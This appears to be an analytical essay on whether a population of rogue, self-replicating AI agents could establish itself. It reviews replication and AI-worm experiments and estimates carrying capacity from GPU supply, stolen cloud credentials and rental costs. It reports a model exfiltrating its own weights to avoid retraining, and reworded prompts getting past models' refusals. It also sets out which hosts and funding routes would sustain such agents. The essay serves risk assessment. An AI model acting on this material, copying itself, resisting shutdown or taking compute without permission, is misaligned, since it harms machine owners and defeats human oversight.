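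*RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the separate skills that replication requires. Its 65 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining a model's weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running there. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. That threshold is low, because an agent with a 7% chance of success on each independent try would meet it.

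The models were good at renting computing power through providers' websites. They failed the kind of identity check that banks use, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running. AISI did not test any agent on the whole sequence, and it does not claim that a model able to do every task could replicate.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies from 2025 that tested copying more directly. Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent could copy itself when given direct access to a second machine. The agent, which ran on an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, succeeded in 70% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would try to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure, and over half of the models did. The agents did not have to break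 into the machines in either study.

### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research published the first test of the whole replication sequence. Each agent started on one machine with a prompt that named a target. Without human help, it had to break into the target, copy a model's weights and the surrounding software to it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

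The researchers made the targets easy. Each had a single planted, low-difficulty weakness, no defences, and enough graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) to run the model that the agent was copying.

The table gives the results for the first target. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. The success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

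| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | All runs | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
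| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 only nine months later, in February 2026. The samples are small, so the rates are approximate, with 95% confidence intervals of about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B.

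Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so the Opus agents ran on Anthropic's servers and copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. Each success therefore produced a Qwen agent, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. An Opus agent could keep adding Qwen agents at the higher rate for as long as its account lasted, but those agents would not inherit its ability.

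Agents often found it easier to break into a target than to set up a working copy on it. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced only six working copies. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47 runs and produced nine. Air and colleagues found that agents usually failed at the later stages because a transfer timed out or because they ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.6 improved mainly at installation, producing 29 working copies from 35 break-ins.

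### Whether the copies could copy themselves

The Palisade team next tested whether a copy of Qwen3.5-122B could repeat the process. Excluding refusals again, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step (9 of 47 runs) to 9% at the second (10 of 114) and 6% at the third (6 of 94). The weaknesses differed from step to step, so these rates are not directly comparable across generations.

The decline appears to have come from installation. Later copies broke into their targets more often than the first agent did, in 107 of 114 runs at the second step and 90 of 94 at the third. But only 9% and 7% of those break-ins led to a working copy, compared with 30% at the first step. Each copy worked from the installation its predecessor left, and a messy one may have made the next transfer harder. If that also happened outside the laboratory, the success rate would fall over the generations, whereas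 the growth equation holds it constant.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software saved the state of a successful copy and started the next step from it. In a harder variant, the agent also had to launch its successor. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

The best-known result is a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. A single chain shows that this can happen but not how often it would succeed. Each machine's settings pointed to only one further target,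 so the chain could get longer but not branch.

Outside experts doubted that this would work so smoothly on a real network. One of them, Watkins, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that replicating a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, which would help hide an agent there but not on an ordinary office network.

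The researchers also think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU machines that are both reachable and vulnerable. They did not test this, because they told the agents which machine to attack.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), by a team led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that used an AI model to decide how to attack each machine. The team let the worm branch freely, so their study comes closer than Palisade's to showing how a population would grow.

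The team used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. They ran it in purpose-built software that had a memory, a library of known weaknesses and ready-made tools for installing copies. The agents had 33 virtual machines to attack, set up like a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others. The network had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewalls.

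Each run started with one agent on one additional machine and lasted seven days. Over 15 runs, the agents identified the weakness on an average of 31.3 machines per run, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working agent on 20.4. The longest line of copies averaged five generations and reached the maximum of seven in two runs. The percentages in the paper are based on different totals, so the counts are clearer. Because the agents sometimes rewrote their own code, the researchers checked the machines directly as well as using the agents' logs.

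Repeated attempts explain much of the result. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other agents tried again on machines where earlier attempts had failed. A population can therefore reach most of a network even when most attempts fail, as long as nothing removes the agents between attempts.

Three machines had flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Given published descriptions of the flaws, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Newly discovered flaws could therefore replenish the supply of vulnerable machines, even if owners steadily fix old flaws.

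### Borrowed computing power

The 20.4 agents were not self-sufficient, because the researchers served the model from a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network so that they could run 15 experiments at once. Each run could make about ten simultaneous requests to the model. An agent that took over one of the five machines designated as having GPUs gained no extra computing power, so the main runs did not test what happens when a worm must find its own computing power.

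Each agent's requests travelled back through its predecessors to the first machine, so switching off that machine would have cut every agent off from its model. The worm's design allows agents to switch to other GPU machines if one fails, but the main runs did not depend on this.

The shared pool may also explain the shape of the growth. Independent units with a constant success rate should increase exponentially, but the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then more slowly, reaching half the network in about five days. Guan and colleagues link the later slowdown to the size of the network and the difficult machines that remained. A fixed supply of computing power would produce the straight line at the start, since 20 agents sharing ten requests can do little more than ten agents can. This explanation is an inference from the set-up that the researchers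 did not test.

The agents cooperated by sharing what they had found and avoiding one another's targets. However, the study did not compare groups of different sizes, so it cannot show whether there is a critical population size.

A separate test measured whether an agent could set up its own model on a GPU machine. The researchers gave it full access to the machine in advance, so it did not have to break in. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 for ordinary copying, in which the new agent could rely on the shared pool. The main runs therefore tested breaking in and spreading, but not running a model independently. Palisade's four-machine chain combined all three on a much smaller scale.

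### Anthropic's tests on small devices

Replication would be easier if agents could use cheap devices as well as powerful servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined this possibility at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In their main replication test, an agent had to spread through a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices.

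According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that the model reached seven in the remaining trial, for a total of 39 out of a possible 40.

This is the highest success rate in any of the experiments, but the test was also the easiest. The devices had an open connection that required no login, so the researchers call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server and installed a different model, with eight billion weights, on them. If the server had stopped, the copying would have stopped too. By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, the small models would not count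 as separate units unless they could help with further attempts.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. He is right that no model copied itself and that the agent did not need to defeat a login. His objection to the set-up is overstated, because the other open-weight models failed under the same favourable conditions. The test did distinguish models that could manage a long installation from those that could not.

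Two further results from Anthropic concern installation, the stage at which many of Palisade's runs failed. A model with nine billion weights got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When agents passed troubleshooting notes to the next generation, the installation success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 华尔街见闻. Palisade's copies did worse at later steps, but a population that kept good notes might do better over time. Either trend would violate the equation's assumption of a constant success rate.

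Speed is another constraint. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If an attempt to spread required 50,000 tokens, the boxes would need about 36 hours to generate them. At that speed, they could make fewer attempts before being lost, so a larger share of attempts would have to succeed to replace the losses.

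Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion weights can already carry out many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. They roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. This forecast is about ability in simplified tests, not whether a population would survive outside them.

### Ability and inclination

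In the Palisade experiments, a prompt told the agents to replicate. The results therefore show what agents can do when instructed, but not whether they would try to replicate unprompted.

Evidence on whether AI agents are inclined to replicate is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, yet AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Agents have tried to copy themselves in particular situations set up by researchers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

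Other tests use the task itself to create pressure to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two such scenarios. In one, an agent has to keep a service running smoothly by balancing work between machines, and the researchers observe whether it replicates itself to do so. In the other, an automated process regularly shuts down some of the deployed services to free up resources, which gives the agent a reason to make more copies.

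Conflicts between agents may have a similar effect. OffSeq's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* concerns Anthropic's tests of how agents interact. But self-replicating malware need not contain the model that wrote it, so an agent that deploys it has not necessarily copied itself.

Refusals also indicate inclination, and they varied widely. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first step, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, but Opus 4 never did. Describing the task differently often overcame Qwen's refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

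Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19% to 7% at the first step and from 6% to 1.4% at the third, and lowers GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. These lower figures are the relevant ones for population growth if each new copy has to decide again whether to accept the task. Low scores can also understate ability, because AISI found that some models avoided tasks on purpose or stopped when they noticed that the environment was simulated.

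A rogue population could arise from agents that replicate only because a person told them to. In the four-machine chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so one instruction was enough for three generations. If a person launched such a chain and then lost control of it, the agents would become rogue.

### How long units would have to last

The growth condition, κq > μ, can turn these success rates into a requirement for survival. For a population to grow on average, its units must last longer than

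break-even lifetime = τ/(κq)

In Palisade's runs, each success added one unit, so κ is 1. Air and colleagues estimate that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt takes an hour, including those that fail, their results imply the following lifetimes:

| Result used for q | Success rate | Break-even lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first step | 33% | 3 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first step | 19% | 5 hours |
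| Qwen3.5-122B, second step | 9% | 11 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third step | 6% | 16 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third step, with refusals as failures | 1.4% | 70 hours |

The lifetimes are short because the researchers supplied a suitable target each time. If only one in 100 machines that an agent tried were vulnerable and had the right GPU, and each try still took an hour, the three hours in the first row would become 300 hours, or 12.5 days. No experiment has measured the real share of suitable machines, yet it affects the lifetimes far more than differences between models do.

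The worm study allows a similar but rougher estimate. If the number of agents rose steadily to half the network in five days and then to about 20 by the seventh, the agents ran for about 85 agent-days and added about 20 copies, or one copy every four agent-days. Over the whole week, additions would therefore have balanced losses if agents had lasted four days on average. In the last two days, about 20 agents added only about two copies a day, which raises the break-even lifetime to about ten days. It would have been much shorter early in a run, when there were few agents and many easy targets. The early period matters more for establishment, but the researchers' shared GPUs also helped most then, because a newly arrived agent would otherwise have had to find its own.

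### The missing loss rate

None of these experiments measured the loss rate. Palisade's targets had no defences, nobody tried to remove the agents from the Toronto network, and Anthropic's devices did not require a login. When the loss rate μ is zero, the growth condition becomes q > 0, and a single success enlarges the population.

The scenario with automatic shutdowns comes closest to filling this gap. It tests whether agents replicate under threat, but researchers could use a similar set-up to measure how many shutdowns a population can withstand. They would remove a fixed share of units each day, count the survivors and raise the share until the population began to shrink. That would give the highest loss rate the agents could offset under those conditions. It would not show the loss rate on real networks, which depends partly on how quickly defenders respond.

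A test of establishment would also have to remove outside support. Switching off the first machine in the main Toronto runs, or the directing server in Anthropic's, would have stopped further spread at once. Palisade's self-hosted copies could have carried on, because each ran the model from its own copy of the weights. But each needed a machine with a suitable GPU, and Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have one.

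## Carrying capacity: how many agents the available hardware could support

A population that replaced its losses would keep growing only until suitable machines became scarce. Ecologists usually describe this slowdown with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate per member while the population is small, and K is the carrying capacity. If K is 1,000, a population of 100 grows at 90% of its unrestricted rate, and a population of 900 grows at 10%. Growth stops at 1,000, and a larger population shrinks.

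Ecologists have long criticised the equation for making K look like a fixed property of a place. André Dhondt objected in *Carrying capacity: a confusing concept* (1988) that biologists used the term in several senses. Nathan Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity* (2008), traced the term to nineteenth-century shipping, where it meant the cargo a vessel could hold. Unlike the size of a ship's hold, the number of cattle a pasture can feed changes with the rain. *The flexible application of carrying capacity in ecology* (Chapman and Byron, 2018) describes a broad collection of methods that share the name.

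The same confusion could arise with AI agents. The physical maximum is the number of units the hardware could run if nobody interfered. The carrying capacity is the number at which additions equal losses, and it is lower because defenders and accidents keep removing units.

Human help can be a scarce resource, as well as hardware. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that depend on people to restore them after failures. As the AI population grows, a limited supply of help is spread across more systems. Rogue agents could expect little such help, so machines and accounts are likely to matter more for them.

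### A formula for agents that occupy machines

In the growth equation, κ, the average number of units that a success adds, is constant. Crawley and Tanaka note that κ would have to depend on population size if computing power, login credentials or recruitable AI systems ran short. A 1969 model by the ecologist Richard Levins suggests a simple way to include this dependence. It describes a species that lives in separate patches of habitat, dying out in some and colonising others.

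For agents, the patches are usable hosts. Suppose there are H of them, each with room for one unit, and that units choose their targets at random. Let p be the chance that an attempt on a free host succeeds. When N hosts are occupied, a fraction N/H of attempts are wasted on them, so

expected change per interval = κpN(1 − N/H) − μN

The change is zero when 1 − N/H = μ/(κp), which gives a carrying capacity of

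K = H(1 − μ/(κp))

This is the logistic equation with r = (κp − μ)/τ. The carrying capacity therefore depends on the loss rate as well as the hardware. With 10,000 hosts, κp = 1 and μ = 0.2, the population settles at 8,000. At that size, 80% of attempts hit occupied hosts, and the other 20% are just enough to replace the losses. If the loss rate doubled, the population would settle at 6,000.

### What happens when owners close some of the hosts

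Suppose that owners make a fraction D of the hosts unusable, for example by fixing a weakness. If agents can't tell which machines are closed and keep trying them, the carrying capacity becomes

K = H(1 − D − μ/(κp))

In the example, closing 80% of the hosts ends the population even though 2,000 usable hosts remain. Only one attempt in five then reaches a usable host, so additions could match losses only if all 2,000 were free, and any surviving agents occupy some of them. Ecologists use the same formula to explain how a species can die out while some of its habitat is intact.

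The result depends on agents wasting attempts on closed machines. If they could recognise closed hosts at no cost but still collided with one another, the population would shrink only in proportion to the hosts that remained:

| Hosts closed | Hosts still usable | Population if agents try closed hosts | Population if agents avoid closed hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 30% | 7,000 | 5,000 | 5,600 |
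| 50% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |

Real agents would probably fall between the last two columns. In the Toronto worm experiment, each new copy received a list of the targets that remained. But checking whether a machine is closed still takes some time, and a fix may not be visible from outside.

The formula also assumes that a host becomes usable again once its unit is gone. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving agents could retake a cleaned machine. But an owner who finds an intruder may fix the weakness too. If every loss closed a host permanently, the population would use up its supply, and its long-term size would depend on how many new hosts appeared. With b new hosts per interval, the population could not stay above

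N = b/μ

If 50 hosts became usable and the population lost 20% of its units in each interval, the long-run limit would be 250 units. This holds whether 10,000 or a million machines were open at the start, although a larger initial supply would allow a higher temporary peak.

The loss rate may also rise with population size, because a large population is easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka mention this as a natural extension of their model. Suppose there are 100,000 hosts, κp = 1 and the loss rate starts at 20%. If the loss rate stayed constant, the population would settle at 80,000. The population would settle at 40,000 if the loss rate rose by one percentage point for every 1,000 units, and at about 7,300 if it rose by one point for every 100. In the last case, the defenders' response would limit the population far more than the hardware did.

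### Estimating the number of usable hosts

A server with eight GPUs could hold several units, so it makes sense to count places for units instead of whole machines. A rough estimate is

H = G × s × a / g

where G is the number of suitable GPUs in the world, s is the share that agents could gain access to and keep using, g is the number of GPUs needed to run one copy of the model, and a is the number of agents that one copy can serve.

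#### GPUs in the world

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates chip sales from company revenue and analysts' reports. Its figures for Nvidia, the largest supplier, add up to about 9.5 million data-centre GPUs sold from January 2022 to late October 2025. About 8.5 million are types with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. The rest are older A100 and A800 chips, some of which have only 40 gigabytes.

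Guan and colleagues estimate a higher figure, 15 to 20 million GPUs over four years, by dividing Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the price of a chip. That revenue also includes networking equipment, so their figure is probably too high. Epoch AI's estimate is more reliable because it uses chip revenue and treats each chip model separately.

Nvidia sold slightly more than a million of these GPUs in the third quarter of 2025. If sales continued at that pace, the number of GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory would have reached about 13 million by the start of December 2026. Actual sales in 2026 may have been higher.

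Many published totals are in H100-equivalents, which are less useful here because they compare chips only by peak computing power, relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a newer B200 as about 2.5 H100s and the slower H20 as only 0.15, although the H20 has enough memory to run the same models. Its totals also include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed, and chips that their owners have retired.

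#### Memory needed by the model

A model's weights occupy memory equal to the number of weights times the bytes used for each. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B on a single A100. Qwen3.5-122B, at 119 gigabytes, needed two H100s.

Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the larger model to about 61 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The model would then fit on one H100, but with little memory to spare. Because each request being handled also takes up memory, the GPU could serve few agents at once.

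#### Agents served by one copy

In the Toronto experiment, an A100 could handle about three requests at once, and a newer RTX PRO 6000 about six. Agents do not need the model while they wait for commands to finish. If each agent needed it half the time, one copy could serve about 6 agents on the A100 or 12 on the RTX PRO 6000. If agents used it almost continuously, the A100 could serve only about three.

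Agents on machines without a GPU can send their requests to a machine that has one. Adding machines without GPUs therefore gives a population more places to act from, but no more computing power. If the five GPU-designated machines in the Toronto network had contained real GPUs, they could have handled 15 to 30 requests at once.

#### The share that agents could use

The most uncertain factor is s. Air and colleagues give no figure for the small fraction of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs. Estimating s would also require knowing how many of those servers have a weakness that agents can exploit and how many owners would fail to notice an intrusion, neither of which the replication experiments measured.

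Ownership gives a little guidance on s. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies probably guard their hardware better than a small firm or university does. But the remaining 29% is not an upper limit for s, because the five companies rent out many of their machines, and a customer can leave a rented machine poorly secured.

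The estimate below uses assumed values from one GPU in 100,000 to one in 100, with one in 1,000 as a middle value. One in 100,000 would be 130 GPUs, or about 16 servers with eight each. One in 100 would be 130,000 GPUs, worth more than $3 billion at Epoch AI's price of $25,000 for an H100. Owners are very unlikely to overlook the loss of that much hardware for long, so the upper value is deliberately generous.

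#### The result

If rogue agents could use one in 1,000 of 13 million GPUs, and each copy of the model needed one GPU and ran six agents, the hardware could support about 78,000 agents. The next table changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Values tried | Places for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable GPUs | 8.5 million to 20 million | 51,000 to 120,000 |
| Share agents could use | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 780 to 780,000 |
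| GPUs per copy | 2 to 1 | 39,000 to 78,000 |
| Agents per copy | 3 to 12 | 39,000 to 156,000 |

Combining all the unfavourable values gives about 130 places for agents, and combining the favourable ones gives 2.4 million. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the share of GPUs that agents could use. A survey of exposed GPU servers could therefore narrow it a lot, while better chip sales figures would barely help.

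These are values of H, and losses keep the population below H. With μ/(κp) = 0.2, the middle estimate of 78,000 places would support about 62,000 agents. If loss rates rose with population size, or owners fixed weaknesses after each loss, the population could be far smaller.

The calculation assumes that agents can use a GPU's full capacity. Many GPUs are already running their owners' work, which leaves less memory for an agent and makes any slowdown easier to notice. But the estimate also excludes consumer graphics cards. Air and colleagues point out that the two smaller Qwen models are within the size range Epoch AI considers practical for a high-end gaming card. These cards could add many hosts, although people often switch their home computers off. Cheaper devices add much less, as Anthropic's slow cluster of TV boxes showed.

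### Stolen, rented and purchased hardware

The estimate covers only machines that agents use without permission. Agents could also rent or buy hardware, or avoid needing their own GPUs by calling a company's model.

| Kind of hosting | What limits the number of agents | How agents lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen GPU machines | Suitable machines that are reachable and poorly secured | The owner notices, repairs the machine or switches it off |
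| Rented GPU machines | Money, identity checks and available supply | The hosting company closes the account, or funds run out |
| Purchased GPUs | Money, delivery and a site with power and cooling | Someone seizes or disconnects the equipment |
| Ordinary machines that call a company's model | Working accounts and their usage limits | The model company closes the account |

Agents that could pay to rent machines would not need to find vulnerable ones. In principle, they could use any GPU on the rental market, a much larger pool than the poorly secured machines. But the hosting company has a record of the customer and can end the rental at any time, so the number of agents that rented hardware could support depends partly on how carefully hosting companies check who is renting.

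A hosting company can't remotely cut off hardware that agents have bought and installed elsewhere. But someone has to receive the equipment, connect it and keep it running. Agents would need to hire or deceive people to do this, which would slow expansion and leave witnesses. Epoch AI gives prices from $25,000 for an H100 to $43,000 for a B300, and a buyer also has to pay for the rest of the server.

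Provider-dependent agents need so little hardware of their own that they are unlikely to run out of machines. Their ceiling is roughly

accounts available at one time × agents that each account can support

The organisation that deploys agents can limit their population in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on population, resources and total spending among the available measures. These caps work only while the agents depend on that organisation's accounts. According to that report, no single party can enforce a shutdown once a population is running elsewhere.

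### Stolen access to cloud services and models

Stolen credentials make these kinds of hosting less distinct. An agent could use a stolen cloud account to rent GPUs at the victim's expense. It could also run provider-dependent agents with a stolen API key, the code that tells a model company which customer to charge. Crawley and Tanaka regard cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency, as a precedent for the theft of computing power.

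The security company GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl* report for 2025 counted 23.8 million new passwords, keys and other secrets leaked in public code on GitHub during 2024. It also found that 70% of the secrets GitGuardian had detected in 2022 still worked. Most of the secrets give access to services other than AI models, so these figures show how slowly owners cancel leaked credentials but don't show how many agents those credentials could support.

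Criminals already steal access to models. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described intruders who did this with stolen cloud credentials. It estimated that, in the worst case, heavy use of the account could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. If one agent used $10 of model access per hour around the clock, $46,000 a day would pay for about 190 agents.

The number of stolen accounts available at any time depends on how quickly agents obtain them and how long they last:

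accounts available = new accounts per day × average days before cut-off

If agents obtained 20 working accounts a day and each lasted three days, they would have about 60 accounts at any time. At ten agents per account, that would support 600 agents. If companies cut off stolen accounts after one day instead, the ceiling would fall to 200, even if just as many credentials leaked. These numbers are illustrative, but if the other inputs stay fixed, the ceiling is always proportional to how long accounts last.

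A model company can also see requests from all of its customers. If it found a pattern common to the rogue agents, it could close many of their accounts together. The owner of a hacked GPU server sees only the activity on that server. Agents that rely on a model company may therefore have a high carrying capacity, but a greater risk of all being shut down at once than agents running on hacked servers.

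### What would raise or lower the ceiling

More hardware would raise the ceiling on agent numbers, but the number of machines that agents could occupy has grown much more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, and much of that growth comes from faster chips. Nvidia sold about 3.8 million data-centre GPUs in 2024 and 3.6 million in roughly the first ten months of 2025, an increase of about 14% in the annual rate.

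However, newer chips can each support more agents. A B200 has at least 192 gigabytes of memory, so Qwen3.5-122B would fit on one with memory left for requests. As these chips replace older ones, g falls and a rises, even if the number of GPUs stays the same.

Improvements in small models also raise the carrying capacity, because they increase both the number of usable hosts and the chance of success on each. Palisade's 27-billion-weight model outperformed the older 122-billion-weight one while using half as many GPUs. If consumer graphics cards could run such a model well enough, possible hosts would extend far beyond data centres.

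The 2026 shortage of memory chips works in the opposite direction. GPUs and servers both need these chips, so a shortage makes new machines more expensive and can delay them. It does not remove machines already installed, so it may slow growth in H without reducing it.

Patching can reduce H directly, but its effect depends on whether owners fix weaknesses faster than new ones appear. Patching a machine that has no GPU, or that no agent would have reached, does little to lower the ceiling for self-hosted agents, so securing GPU servers would do more per machine.

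Ownership could also become more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. If a few companies with good security come to own most GPUs, s could fall even as G rises. But a serious weakness at one of them would then expose far more hardware than a weakness at a small firm.

### Whether the strongest models need clusters too large to hide

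The estimate so far is for models that run on one or two GPUs. Air and colleagues think the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. If so, rogue agents might not be able to run them without attracting attention.

A hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 10,000 gigabytes of memory, not counting the memory needed to process requests. Holding it would take 125 H100s, or about 16 servers with eight GPUs each. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the chips would draw up to 90 kilowatts and the whole installation roughly twice that. Many commercial buildings could supply this much power, though a home could not.

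The servers could be in different places. A model can be split by layers, with each server running some of the layers and passing its result to the next. If the result for each token took up 33 kilobytes, a connection carrying one gigabyte per second could transfer about 30,000 tokens per second. Delay would be a bigger problem than bandwidth. With 50 milliseconds between servers, a token would take about 0.8 seconds to pass through all 16, and an attempt requiring 50,000 tokens would take at least 11 hours. Many agents could use the model in parallel, but each would be slow.

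Such a system would be easier to hide if its servers looked like ordinary rentals, because renting a server with eight GPUs is routine. But it would be fragile, because without spare servers, losing any one would stop the model for every agent that used it. If each server had a 5% chance of being lost on a given day, all 16 would last the day only 44% of the time, compared with 95% for a small model on a single server with the same risk.

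Model size matters less if rogue agents don't need the strongest models. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could switch to a smaller model, or train one to imitate a larger one. Guan and colleagues, whose worm used a model that runs on one GPU, argue that good software and reference material can make up for much of what a small model lacks. But both groups tested easy, undefended targets. Against competent defenders, a small model might add too few units to replace those it loses, however many hosts it could run on.

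The disagreement is therefore mainly about how capable a model must be to survive outside a laboratory. If a model that runs on one GPU is capable enough, the size of the strongest models offers little protection. If survival takes a model that needs 125 GPUs, the 13,000 GPUs in the middle estimate could run only about 100 copies, and agents would first have to assemble the right servers into working groups. Each copy might serve many agents, but defenders would have to find at most about 100 systems.

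## Money: whether agents could pay for their own upkeep

Agents that rent their hardware need an income to pay for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse AI systems that could fund and extend their own operation without human help. Such a system breaks even when its expected income over some period at least equals its running costs:

income ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

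Failed attempts are on the list because an agent pays for computing power whether or not a job succeeds.

### From breaking even to multiplying

A unit that breaks even can keep running but cannot pay for another. If it earns y a month, its upkeep is c and starting another unit costs S, then

units added per unit per month = (y − c)/S

Suppose a unit earns $1,800 a month, spends $1,500 on upkeep, and gives each new unit a $1,500 reserve to cover upkeep while it looks for work. Its $300 monthly surplus pays for one new unit every five months, so a population of these units would grow by 20% a month.

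Some units will also disappear for reasons other than money, such as a hosting company closing an account. If a fraction m of the population disappears this way each month, the population grows only if

y > c + mS

If the population loses 10% of its units a month, each unit in the example has to earn more than $1,650. If every unit earned exactly $1,500, the population would cover its bills but still die out, because it could not replace any unit that someone shut down.

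A smaller reserve would speed up growth. If each new unit started with a week's upkeep (about $350), the same surplus would pay for one roughly every five weeks. But each new unit would have only a week to find an income, so more would probably fail.

### Rental prices

One A100 can run either of the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues put its price at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 for a month of continuous use. The two H100s that the larger model needed cost $5 to $8 an hour together, or about $3,650 to $5,840 a month. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists that hosting company's rates in November 2026, including a cheaper tier for some cards.

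| Hardware | Price per hour | Upkeep per month |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 (Air and colleagues) | $1 to $2 | $730 to $1,460 |
| One A100 PCIe (Runpod) | $1.19 to $2.09 | $869 to $1,526 |
| Two H100s (Air and colleagues) | $5 to $8 | $3,650 to $5,840 |
| Two H100 PCIes (Runpod) | $3.98 to $5.78 | $2,905 to $4,219 |
| One RTX 5090 gaming card (Runpod) | $1.39 | $1,015 |

Renting a gaming card saves little, and the RTX 5090 costs more than an A100 on the cheaper tier.

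Prices can change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average H100 price of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the price for immediate rental of the older A100 rose 20% between March and September 2026, and that the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%. A 20% increase would raise the upkeep in the example from $1,500 to $1,800 and eliminate the surplus.

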